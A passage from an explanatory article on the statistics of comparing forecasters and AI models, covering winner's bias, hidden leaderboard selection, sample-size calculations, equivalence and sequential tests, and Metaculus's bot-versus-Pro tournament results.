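A simple correction moves each score towards the average of the field. If skill and luck are both roughly normal, the best estimate of an entrant's lead over the average is its observed lead multiplied by

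V_skill / (V_skill + V_luck),

where V_skill is the variance of true skill across the field and V_luck is the squared standard error of a score. If the two are equal, a bot that scores 0.160 in a field averaging 0.170 has an estimated skill of 0.165. Scoring the winner on new questions is better still, because its earlier luck does not carry over.

Kenneth Hung and William Fithian proved in 2019 that, under fairly mild conditions, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough to show that the winner is the best, even though the winner was picked for its score. The test needs no correction for the number of entrants, because an entrant behind the runner-up must have had even worse luck than the runner-up if it is truly the best. But the test is often hard to pass, since the top two are usually close. In the example, A leads B by only 0.4 standard errors.

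### Aldous's paradox

The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the most skilled entrants. Aldous also ran his simulated 100-question tournaments with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. Each forecast missed the true probability by that contestant's typical error, upwards or downwards at random. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won, even though the better of two forecasters usually wins a head-to-head contest.

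The best forecasters make nearly the same predictions, so they get nearly the same score and together have little more chance of ranking first than one of them would alone. Less accurate forecasters differ from one another, and a few of them happen to err toward the outcomes that occur, which can put them ahead of the best forecasters.

The trade-off is easiest to see in the earlier example where every true probability is 50%. A contestant who says 50% plus or minus σ has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + σ², and over n questions the average varies around it with a standard deviation of σ/√n. A contestant whose luck is z standard deviations better than expected therefore scores

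0.25 + σ² − zσ/√n.

A forecaster whose luck is z standard deviations better than average gets the lowest, and so best, score when their error σ is z/(2√n), where n is the number of questions. With 100 questions and z = 2, that error is 0.10 and the score is 0.24, against 0.25 for a perfect forecaster. The 100th best contestant in Aldous's field has an error of 0.10, and with dozens of contestants close to that level, one of them will probably be this lucky. With 400 questions the best error for a lucky forecaster falls to 0.05, so the winners of longer tournaments tend to be more accurate.

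The paradox also fades when no contestant's forecasts are close to the true probabilities. When Aldous raised the range of typical errors to 10–40 or 15–45 points, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, though less accurate ones still won more often than one might expect. Large errors worsen a score so much that a contestant with an error of 30 points needs far more luck to win.

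How much of this applies to real tournaments depends mainly on whether forecasters err independently, which Aldous considers his least realistic assumption. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a field of 300 has far fewer than 300 separate chances to be lucky. Superforecasters picked for their results in one year also stayed accurate in the next two, which is evidence that doing well reflects skill. Aldous thinks using tournament results to pick out talent still deserves scrutiny.

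Under a proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but a contestant who cares only about first place can improve their chance of winning by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky.

### Attempts that nobody reports

All these corrections require knowing the number of entrants, but a leaderboard may not show every entrant. Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform that compares models head to head, then released the best one. The published score of a model chosen this way has a winner's bias that outsiders cannot calculate.

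Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, turn the problem round and calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive. Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than a given rival. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies get nearly the same score and offer little choice. If ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's, then the variants' leads over the rival have a correlation of

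r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b)).

The lead remains statistically significant after k attempts if the largest of k normal variables with correlation r would be that large less than 5% of the time. With ρ_b at 0.5, 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts over the range of similarity that Yang and Chen consider.

They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average over several benchmarks. The leading model in its first version was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its rival. Bonferroni, which needs no assumption about similarity, would allow 11 attempts. Yang and Chen's own figures vary widely with the lowest correlation between any two variants:

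| Lowest correlation between variants | Attempts survived, allowing for error in the estimated ρ_b | Attempts survived, also allowing for error in the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 82 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more | 100 or more |

The lead would survive 27 attempts on the stricter calculation only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. Yang and Chen measured 12 families of public models on the same leaderboard, and every family had at least one pair with a correlation of 0.79 or lower. Variants in private families may be more alike, so this casts doubt on the lead but doesn't refute it. Another model was 3.01 standard errors ahead on the leaderboard's second version, and its lead survived 27 attempts even with a correlation of 0.56. Only three of 394 leads between neighbouring models passed even an uncorrected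 test, so most leads are too small for hidden attempts to matter.

The correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family that Yang and Chen trained themselves, two variants typically had a correlation of 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 in their overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to a benchmark with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The variants agreed much less on the small benchmark, which supplied 91% of the random variation. The correlation also depends on what counts as a random draw, and it rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the large benchmark instead of single questions.

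The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. The calculation is invalid if the developer used benchmark scores to design later variants. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers to report how many variants they tried and provide a record of when they fixed the set. Testing the chosen model on new questions avoids the problem, because those questions weren't used to choose it.

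## How many questions does it take to detect a real difference?

In the running example, forecaster B led A by 0.015 in Brier score over 100 questions, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.14. If B really is better by 0.015, a test on 100 independent questions would reach significance only about 32% of the time, so a non-significant result was more likely than not. Organisers can calculate in advance how many questions would give the test a reasonable chance of detecting a difference that size.

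### The sample-size formula

Write δ for the true gap in expected score, σ for the standard deviation of the per-question score differences, and N for the number of independent questions. The standard error is σ/√N, so in a large sample the test statistic varies around δ√N/σ with a standard deviation of about 1. The result is significant when the statistic exceeds 1.96. A normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time, so 80% power requires a mean 0.84 above the threshold:

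δ√N/σ = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which gives N = (2.80σ/δ)².

Detecting a gap of 0.015 when the standard deviation is 0.10 takes about 350 questions. If the questions come in the clusters of five described earlier, which multiply the variance by 2.2, it takes about 770 questions, or 154 clusters.

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in clusters of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 90 | 190 |
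| 0.015 | 350 | 770 |
| 0.01 | 780 | 1,730 |
| 0.005 | 3,140 | 6,910 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. In practice the increase may be smaller, because forecasters with similar scores often make similar forecasts, which reduces σ.

A test with just enough questions to make the true gap 1.96 standard errors is too small, because the observed gap will fall short of the true one half the time and miss significance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* compares two language models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which differ by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark, with a p-value of 0.049. If that is the true gap, another sample of the same size would have about an even chance of reaching significance, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 20,000 questions.

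When power is low, the leads that reach significance are also too large on average. With 100 questions, B's observed lead has to exceed about 0.020 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.015, the significant leads will average about 0.026.

For right-or-wrong answers, the models' accuracies and the correlation between the models determine σ. *Resolution Diagnostics* gives an example in which comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 questions. It also describes an easy mistake that gives about half that number. Several standard calculators return the size of each group in a comparison of two separate groups. Multiplying that size by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gives 515, because the calculation counts the variance of only one model.

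Miller's version of the formula also covers repeated answers from each model. In the earlier example, randomness between runs accounted for 0.002 of the 0.01 variance, so unlimited runs per question would reduce the number of questions needed from 350 to 280.

### Choosing the sources as well as the number

Before anyone answers the questions, the organisers also need to know how strongly questions in the same cluster are correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether earlier results can supply that figure. One benchmark it used, GSM-Symbolic, generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates.

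Qiu estimated the correlation from 15 of the original questions and used it to predict how much the standard deviation would grow on the other 85. He predicted a ratio of 3.49 and measured 3.52. The square root of the simple variance inflation, 1 + (m − 1)r, gave only 2.77. That formula doesn't account for 100 templates being a large share of those available, which makes a sample of 100 unusually precise.

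On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, clustering matters much less. Forty tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The published results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict this effect for a typical new system, and the results of three were nearly as good.

Earlier results are most useful when a benchmark has few sources. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, a cluster bootstrap had only one cluster to resample, and its nominal 95% intervals never contained the true score. Intervals that Qiu widened using the correlation in earlier systems' results contained the true score about 95% of the time. Qiu's figures are for single scores, so someone planning a comparison would need to estimate the correlation from score differences.

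### A limit that needs only the forecasts

MacKay's upper limit on the standard error of the average Brier difference requires no outcomes. Once the two forecasts, a and b, are fixed, chance affects the difference on a question only through the term −2y(a − b), where y is the outcome (1 or 0). If the event has true probability p, y has variance p(1 − p), so the difference has variance 4p(1 − p)(a − b)². The factor 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. If the outcomes are independent, the variances add up, and the average difference over N questions has variance

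(1/N²) × the sum of 4p(1 − p)(a − b)² ≤ (1/N²) × the sum of (a − b)² = d²/N,

where d is the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. The standard deviation of the average is therefore at most d/√N.

The score differences must be independent, because positive correlation between them can raise the true standard deviation above the limit. Like Lai and colleagues' method, the calculation also treats the questions as fixed, so it supports claims only about the questions asked.

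The limit also shows why good forecasters are hard to tell apart. Suppose A knows every true probability and B is typically off by 0.1. The expected gap is then 0.1² = 0.01, σ is at most 0.1, and detecting the gap with 80% power takes up to 780 questions. If B is typically off by 0.05, the gap falls to 0.0025 and detecting it takes up to 3,140 questions.

In the World Cup tournament that MacKay won by 0.002, players gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each of the 64 matches. MacKay scored −0.298 on his scale, where higher is better. Giving each result a probability of one third scores −0.333, and using historical frequencies scores −0.327. If his probabilities and the runner-up's typically differed by 0.1, the standard error of the gap between their scores could be as large as 0.0125, six times the margin. Detecting a true gap of 0.002 with 80% power could then take almost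 20,000 matches, or about 300 World Cups. MacKay estimates that the rank of each of the leading 15 to 20 players is uncertain by three to five positions either way.

### Detecting an edge of 0.01

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes how it tests its own product in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), but keeps the product's internals secret. It tests its systems on 1,907 questions that have already resolved, and lets them search only web pages from before the outcome was known. It scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and numerical ones on a similar scale.

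On 1,810 questions that both systems answered, FutureSearch's system beat an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003. This implies that the per-question difference has a standard deviation of about 0.065. About 330 independent questions would have been enough for 80% power by the formula above, and the other 1,500 make the estimate more precise.

Another pair of agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, differed by 0.0005 with a p-value of 0.85. FutureSearch calls this a tie and says it would persist on a question set several times larger. If the true gap is 0.0005, detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 400,000 questions. At the company's price of about $1 per forecast, that would cost about $400,000 per system.

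FutureSearch resamples individual questions, so its intervals are too narrow if many questions depend on the same events. It acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark by using it repeatedly during development, which would favour FutureSearch's own system. It is still right that a few dozen questions are too few to show which of two competent forecasters is better.

### Small benchmarks

Many AI benchmarks are far smaller than this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the sizes in the table. The last column applies the sample-size formula to models like those above, with accuracies of 60–65%, a correlation of 0.3 and one answer per question:

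| Benchmark | Questions | Gap detectable with 80% power (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | About 41 |
| MLE Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | About 19 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | About 300 | About 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | About 7 |

The normal approximation is also poor at these sample sizes. Bowyer and colleagues simulated models of known accuracy and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap had the same problem. If a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, both methods give an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%.

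Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals run from about 84% to 100%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems. These methods describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't make up for having too few questions. At 100 questions, the shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is a smaller problem than the lack of power.

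### Showing that two forecasters are equally good

A test with low power usually misses real gaps, so a large p-value does not show that the gap is zero. With 100 questions, the test misses a true gap of 0.015 about two times in three.

No finite number of questions can show that two forecasters are exactly equal, so an analyst who wants to claim equivalence chooses a margin and tests whether the gap is smaller than that. The null hypothesis is no longer that there is no gap, but that one forecaster is better by at least the margin. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for a lead of that size in each direction, and declare equivalence if both reject. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

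Suppose A and B answer 1,000 independent questions, B leads by 0.003, the standard deviation is again 0.10 and the margin is 0.01. The standard error is 0.0032. An ordinary test gives t = 0.95 and a p-value of 0.34, which settles nothing. The equivalence tests give

(0.010 − 0.003)/0.0032 = 2.2 and (0.010 + 0.003)/0.0032 = 4.1.

Both test statistics exceed the one-sided threshold of 1.645, and the larger p-value is 0.014. The 90% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.008, so the analyst can conclude that neither forecaster is better by as much as 0.01.

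With only 100 questions, the 90% interval would extend 0.016 either side of the observed gap, so no result could show equivalence within 0.01. If the forecasters are equally good, 80% power to show equivalence takes about 860 questions. A buyer who only wants to know that a cheaper system is not worse by 0.01 or more needs one of the two tests, which takes about 620 questions for the same power.

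Two earlier comparisons show why a high p-value is not enough to establish equivalence. In the Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and bots in early 2026, the 90% interval runs from about 4.3 points per question in the professionals' favour to 1.8 in the bots', so the data show equivalence only within a margin larger than 4.3 points. For the two Claude agents, FutureSearch's figures imply an interval of roughly −0.004 to 0.005. If the questions are independent, this narrow interval, not the p-value of 0.85, shows that the agents are equivalent within 0.01.

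### Choosing a margin

The margin should be the smallest gap that would change a decision. The analyst has to set it before seeing the scores, because any two forecasters count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

A forecaster whose probabilities typically miss by 20 percentage points would have to reduce that error to 17.3 points to lower its Brier score by 0.01. FutureSearch considers an edge of 0.01 substantial because, on questions with a market price, it often determines whether to buy or sell.

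Whether a statistically clear improvement is worth paying for depends on what the forecasts are for. When the company ran one model, GPT-5.5, in the vendor's own agent software, the score improved by 0.009 (p < 0.001), but each forecast cost about four times as much.

A margin set in Brier score can also hide differences that matter. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3% and a forecaster says 3%. The error adds only 0.0007 to the expected Brier score, far below a margin of 0.01, but an insurer who relied on that forecast would overestimate the risk tenfold. For rare events, the analyst should set the margin in log score or in money.

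### Why nightly checking produces false positives

The calculations so far assume that the analyst chooses the number of questions in advance and tests once. Many leaderboards update every night, and a reader may keep checking until a gap becomes significant and then announce a winner. Each check is another chance for the statistic to pass 1.96 by luck, even if the two entrants are equally good.

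The checks are correlated. The statistics after 100 and 110 questions have a correlation of 0.95, so checking again after ten more questions adds little risk of a false positive. By 400 questions, the correlation with the statistic at 100 falls to 0.5. The risk of a false positive therefore keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With unlimited questions, the statistic is certain to pass 1.96 at some point.

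In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated a t-test at the 5% level on 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters. When they also ran the test after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts, it wrongly found a difference 12% of the time. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) simulated continuous checking with the Diebold–Mariano test. Its false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5% after about 100 forecasts and kept rising.

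Comparing more models increases the risk of a false claim about their ranking. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the leaderboard 200 times. Methods that should produce a false claim about the ranking in at most 5% of runs produced one in 30% to 51%.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Henzi and Ziegel's solution treats the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that A is at least as good as B, and that A gives an event 60% while B gives it 80%. Under the Brier score, A has the better expected score if the true probability is below the midpoint, 70%. An imaginary gambler who suspects that the probability is really 75% starts with one unit of money and makes a bet that multiplies it by

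- 0.75/0.70 = 1.07 if the event happens;
- 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 if it does not.

If the true probability is 70%, the expected multiplier is 0.7 × 1.07 + 0.3 × 0.83 ≈ 1, and if the probability is lower, the gambler expects to lose money. The gambler reinvests everything on the next question. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's total, called an e-value, cannot grow in expectation, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The analyst can therefore check after every question and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the total reaches 20.

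If B is right and every event has an 80% chance, these bets take about 160 questions on average to reach 20 units. A one-sided t-test with a fixed sample needs about 100 questions for 80% power. Henzi and Ziegel also found that the t-test and the Diebold–Mariano test generally had more power than their method, especially for forecasts made several periods ahead.

Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is also very strong, since it requires A to be at least as good as B on every question. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is much worse than a rival six days a week and slightly better on Sundays. With enough data, Henzi and Ziegel's test would reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, even though the rival is clearly better overall.

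Choe and Ramdas therefore test the average difference between the forecasters' scores so far. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average. Their main method requires bounded scores, such as the Brier score, but allows one forecaster's advantage to change over time.

Rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport show how much the choice of test matters. Over about 1,800 days, one statistical method had an average Brier score of 0.109 and another 0.114 (lower is better). A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, run once, gives a p-value of 0.02. Henzi and Ziegel's e-value is over 100, which is strong evidence that the better-scoring method was ahead at least some of the time. Choe and Ramdas's e-value for the average difference is 1.3, far short of the threshold of 20. Showing that one method is better on average, using a test that allows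 continuous checking, would take more data than this.

With enough data, even small differences become detectable. Choe and Ramdas compared baseball forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with bookmakers' odds over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019. The bookmakers' Brier score was better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. It took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, for the interval to consistently exclude zero.

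Checking results continuously requires more questions than testing once. In the running example, if the score differences are normal with a known standard deviation, a standard confidence sequence raises the threshold from 1.96 to at least 3.04 standard errors. Detecting the gap of 0.015 with 80% power by a given date then takes about 670 independent questions instead of 350, though the analyst can stop early if the lead is large. *Resolution Diagnostics* found that the threshold roughly doubled on a real leaderboard, which would require almost three times as many questions as a single test.

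Khosravi and Huo extend the betting method to the ranks of all the models on a benchmark. Their method lets an evaluator stop testing a model once its rank is clear enough, which reduces computing costs. It requires a fixed list of models, so it does not cover a leaderboard that new models join every week. On a fixed benchmark, it also requires the questions to be in random order.

In forecasting tournaments, many questions are open at once, and forecasters answer later ones before earlier ones resolve. Choe and Ramdas describe a confidence sequence for such overlapping forecasts as an unsolved problem. A simpler option is to schedule a few checks in advance and use a higher threshold at each. With five equally spaced checks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses a threshold of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the running example, this method requires at most about 430 independent questions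 for 80% power, and often fewer because the contest can end early.

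## What do tests show when AI and human forecasters answer the same questions?

Each season since 2024, Metaculus has asked AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, the same set of about 100 questions about future events. Many claims that AI matches the best human forecasters rest on questions that had already resolved, where search results may have leaked the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own and other research, gives this as a reason to distrust such claims.

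*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports results from spring 2026. A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after an hour and a half. Metaculus drew about a third of these questions at random for the Pros, who had three days to answer each one. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. For each question, it then combined each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

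### The head-to-head score

On each question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. This is 100 times the difference between the two log scores, with positive numbers favouring the bots. A t-test on the head-to-head scores is therefore a paired t-test on log scores.

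Suppose the bots forecast 80% and the Pros forecast 90%. The bots score −11.8 if the event happens and +69.3 if it does not. If the true probability is 90%, the bots lose 3.7 points on average. If it is 85%, they gain 0.4 points on average, even though the Pros do better on 85% of such questions.

Similarly, in spring 2026, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the Pros' average lead was only 1.25 points. A sign test, which ignores the size of each win, gives a p-value of about 0.01, while a two-sided t-test on the scores gives 0.49.

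Suppose the true probability is always 50% and the Pros always forecast 50%. A bot team whose forecasts are 8 percentage points too high or too low, at random, would lose about 1.25 points per question. A team whose forecasts are off by 29 percentage points would lose about 20 points per question.

### Choosing the bots on separate questions

The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, of which there were 198 in spring 2026. Metaculus calls this selection a "qualification tournament" and compares it to how it picks the Pros, based on their record in past tournaments.

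Metaculus picked the ten bots using separate qualifying questions, so any luck that helped them get picked did not carry over to the questions they shared with the Pros. Picking the ten bots that did best on the shared questions would have biased the comparison in the bots' favour. The individual bots' average scores on those questions had standard errors of roughly three points or more. If all 173 bots were equally good and their errors were independent, the top ten would score about two standard errors, or six points, above the average bot through luck alone. Real bots differ in skill and share some of their errors, so the bias would be smaller, but the gap being tested was only 1.25 points.

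The choice of questions changed which bots made the team. The top ten on all 297 questions included cassi and jonahSingerbot, which ranked fourth and sixth among the bots on the shared questions. The top ten on the qualifying questions alone included laertes and nostreambot instead. Neither laertes nor nostreambot made the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together on the shared questions.

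Choosing the team on separate questions makes the result a fair measure of that team, but the team may not contain the ten best bots. Metaculus also has to choose the team's size. In the first season, it tried several sizes on the qualifying questions and chose nine bots, and the same method led it to choose a single bot the next season. Since early 2025, it has always taken the top ten. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well against the Pros, and a team of four did best. Reporting only the result for four would have brought back the selection bias, because Metaculus learned which size did best from the same questions used to compare the bots with the Pros.

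### Six seasons of results

Metaculus has published six comparisons. The last column puts all the p-values on the same footing:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Published p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0007 (one-sided), 0.0014 (two-sided) | 0.0014 |
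| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 (one-sided) | About 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1, from the p-value | 0.935 (two-sided) | 0.935 |

A two-sided test counts a large lead for either team as evidence against equality, while a one-sided test counts only a lead for the Pros. When the Pros are ahead, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. The published p-value for spring 2026, 0.247, is one-sided, while the summer value, 0.935, is two-sided. Comparing them directly overstates how much the evidence changed, because the two-sided value for spring is 0.49.

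The choice of test also affects the result for Q4 2024, the only one of the first four seasons that Metaculus does not count as a clear win for the Pros. Its two-sided p-value was 0.079. The one-sided test that Metaculus used in later seasons would have given 0.04, making it the Pros' fourth significant win in a row. A one-sided test is legitimate if the analyst chooses the direction before seeing the results, but switching between one-sided and two-sided tests makes seasons hard to compare. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the p-values for the first four seasons together without saying which are one-sided.

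### What the 2026 results rule out

The interval for spring 2026 implies a standard error of 1.82 points, and multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, the number of questions needed to detect it with 80% power is

(2.80 × 18.15/1.25)² ≈ 1,650.

At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed by then. Detecting a true lead of 0.26 points, the gap in the summer, would take about 38,000 questions if the standard deviation stayed the same.

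The spring contest had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about five points or more. But at the 95% level, it rules out a lead of more than 4.87 points for the Pros or more than 2.37 for the bots. The summer result is less precise. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could be ahead by around six points.

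If the true gap was the same in both seasons, weighting the two results by their precision puts the Pros ahead by 1.0 point, with an interval from 4.1 points ahead to 2.1 points behind. A lead of 4.1 points would not be negligible. On questions with a true probability of 50%, a team whose forecasts were off by 14 percentage points would trail a perfect team by about four points.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (November 2026) wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. He cites contests other than the two team contests of 2026, including ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. The bots finished slightly behind in both team contests, and neither result shows that bots and humans are equally good.

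### Did the bots catch up?

The evidence that the gap shrank is much stronger than the evidence about who is ahead now. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bots' average score rose by 18.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.7 points (p ≈ 0.0001).

The spring 2026 test could detect a gap less than half as large as the Q2 2025 test could, so a weaker test does not explain why the Pros' lead was no longer significant. The two tests had a similar number of questions, but scores varied much less from question to question in spring 2026, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with 42 in Q2 2025.

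A change in the types of question explains little of the smaller gap. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst in Q2 2025, fell from 17 that season to nine in spring 2026. But reweighting the Q2 2025 scores to match the later mix changes the average only from −20.0 to −18.7. The bots' scores also improved on every type, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numerical ones.

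Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap between the teams' scores. If both teams are almost certain of the right answer, their scores will be nearly equal whatever their skill. Rankings of individuals are less sensitive to this because they depend on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps. These rankings also shifted toward the bots. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together, Pros took all of the top ten places in Q2 2025, nine in spring 2026 and six that summer. Part of that shift may be luck, because the number of bots grew from 96 to 173 to 274, so more of them could do well by chance.

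The four earlier seasons show no clear trend. Metaculus suggested that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout, and the data are consistent with that. The precision-weighted average of the four scores is −14.9, and if the true score had stayed constant, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

Yet the bots were probably getting better during that period. Metaculus entered a simple bot running GPT-4o every season, and its rank fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, then 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The comparison is imperfect because the bot's model and prompt both changed slightly. Metaculus suggests that the Pros may have improved too, as they learned to work together and gained access to better AI tools. The head-to-head score measures only the gap between the teams, so it can't show how much each one improved.

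### Rankings among the bots

Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten bots in spring 2026 clearly stood out from the rest. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points per question, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. The 5.7-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is still worth examining.

GreeneiBot2 led mmBot, which had the lowest average of the ten, by 5.7 points. If their scores were unrelated, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.8 points, and the difference would be barely significant in an ordinary test. But this is the largest gap among the 45 possible pairs, and the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of 3.26 standard errors. The lead would meet that threshold only if the two bots' scores had a correlation of about 0.6 or more. Checking this requires a paired test on the individual questions. For bots closer together in the ranking,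 Metaculus's conclusion holds.

Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own, most using the same prompt with different language models. When it ranked them against one another, GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting came first with 11.3 points, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9. Metaculus considered the lead too small to call GPT-5.1 the best. In Q2 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 had significantly outperformed every model outside the o3 family.

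Metaculus surveyed bot makers to learn what made their bots successful, and tested whether each of 33 bot features was linked to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two such results on average, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### Eight wins out of eight

Metaculus found stronger evidence that reasoning settings matter. It ran eight models in two versions, one standard and one with more reasoning, and the version with more reasoning scored better in all eight pairs. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the probability of this result would be (1/2)⁸ = 0.004, the one-sided p-value that Metaculus reports. The two-sided p-value is 0.008.

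The pairs are not independent, as Metaculus acknowledges, because all the bots answered the same questions. If more reasoning leads models to give slightly higher probabilities to no change, and little happened to change that spring, all eight versions with more reasoning would have benefited from the same luck. More change that spring might have reversed all eight results.

Correlation between the differences can raise the p-value substantially. Suppose the eight differences in average score are normally distributed and more reasoning has no effect on expected scores. If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.5, there is a one in nine chance that all eight favour more reasoning, which gives a p-value of 0.11. Even a correlation of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.05.

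A better test would average the eight score differences on each question, then run a paired t-test on those averages across the roughly 300 questions. Any luck that the pairs share on a question would then count only once, and the test would take into account the size of each win as well as its direction. Including size could strengthen the case for reasoning, because GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points with the high setting and 4.6 with the standard one, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors even if the two bots' scores were unrelated.

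Earlier results were mixed. In Q2 2025, more reasoning helped o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but o3 did worse on its high setting than on its standard one. The eight wins make it more likely that more reasoning helps current models, but they are weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.004 suggests.

### What the two teams represent

The main contest compares two combined forecasts, so it does not show how a typical bot compares with a typical Pro. On the joint leaderboard for spring 2026, the ten Pros averaged 22.6 points per question, while GreeneiBot2, the highest-ranked bot, scored 20.5. The bots appear to have gained more from being combined. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The Pros may have gained less because they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. People who share information tend to make similar errors,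 and taking the median does not cancel shared errors.

Combining more bots does not always help. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, so a claim that AI has nearly caught up with the Pros applies to a small team of leading bots.

The Pros may use AI tools in their research, but those Metaculus asked said that working together and borrowing one another's habits had helped them more. The contest therefore compares a group of human experts who cooperate, with some help from AI, to programs that work separately.

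The two sides also had different amounts of time. The Pros had three days to investigate a question and reconsider their answers. The bots had only the last 90 minutes, but they could search for news that appeared after a Pro's last update. The contest does not show which advantage helped more, or how the Pros would have done with 90 minutes.

Finally, the tests treat the shared questions as independent, but in Q3 2024 some were plainly related. For example, Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on a certain date, whether it would exceed $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. Metaculus gave related questions less weight that season, and in Q1 2025 it chose the shared questions by hand to avoid correlated outcomes. By spring 2026 it was doing neither, instead drawing the shared questions at random and weighting them equally.

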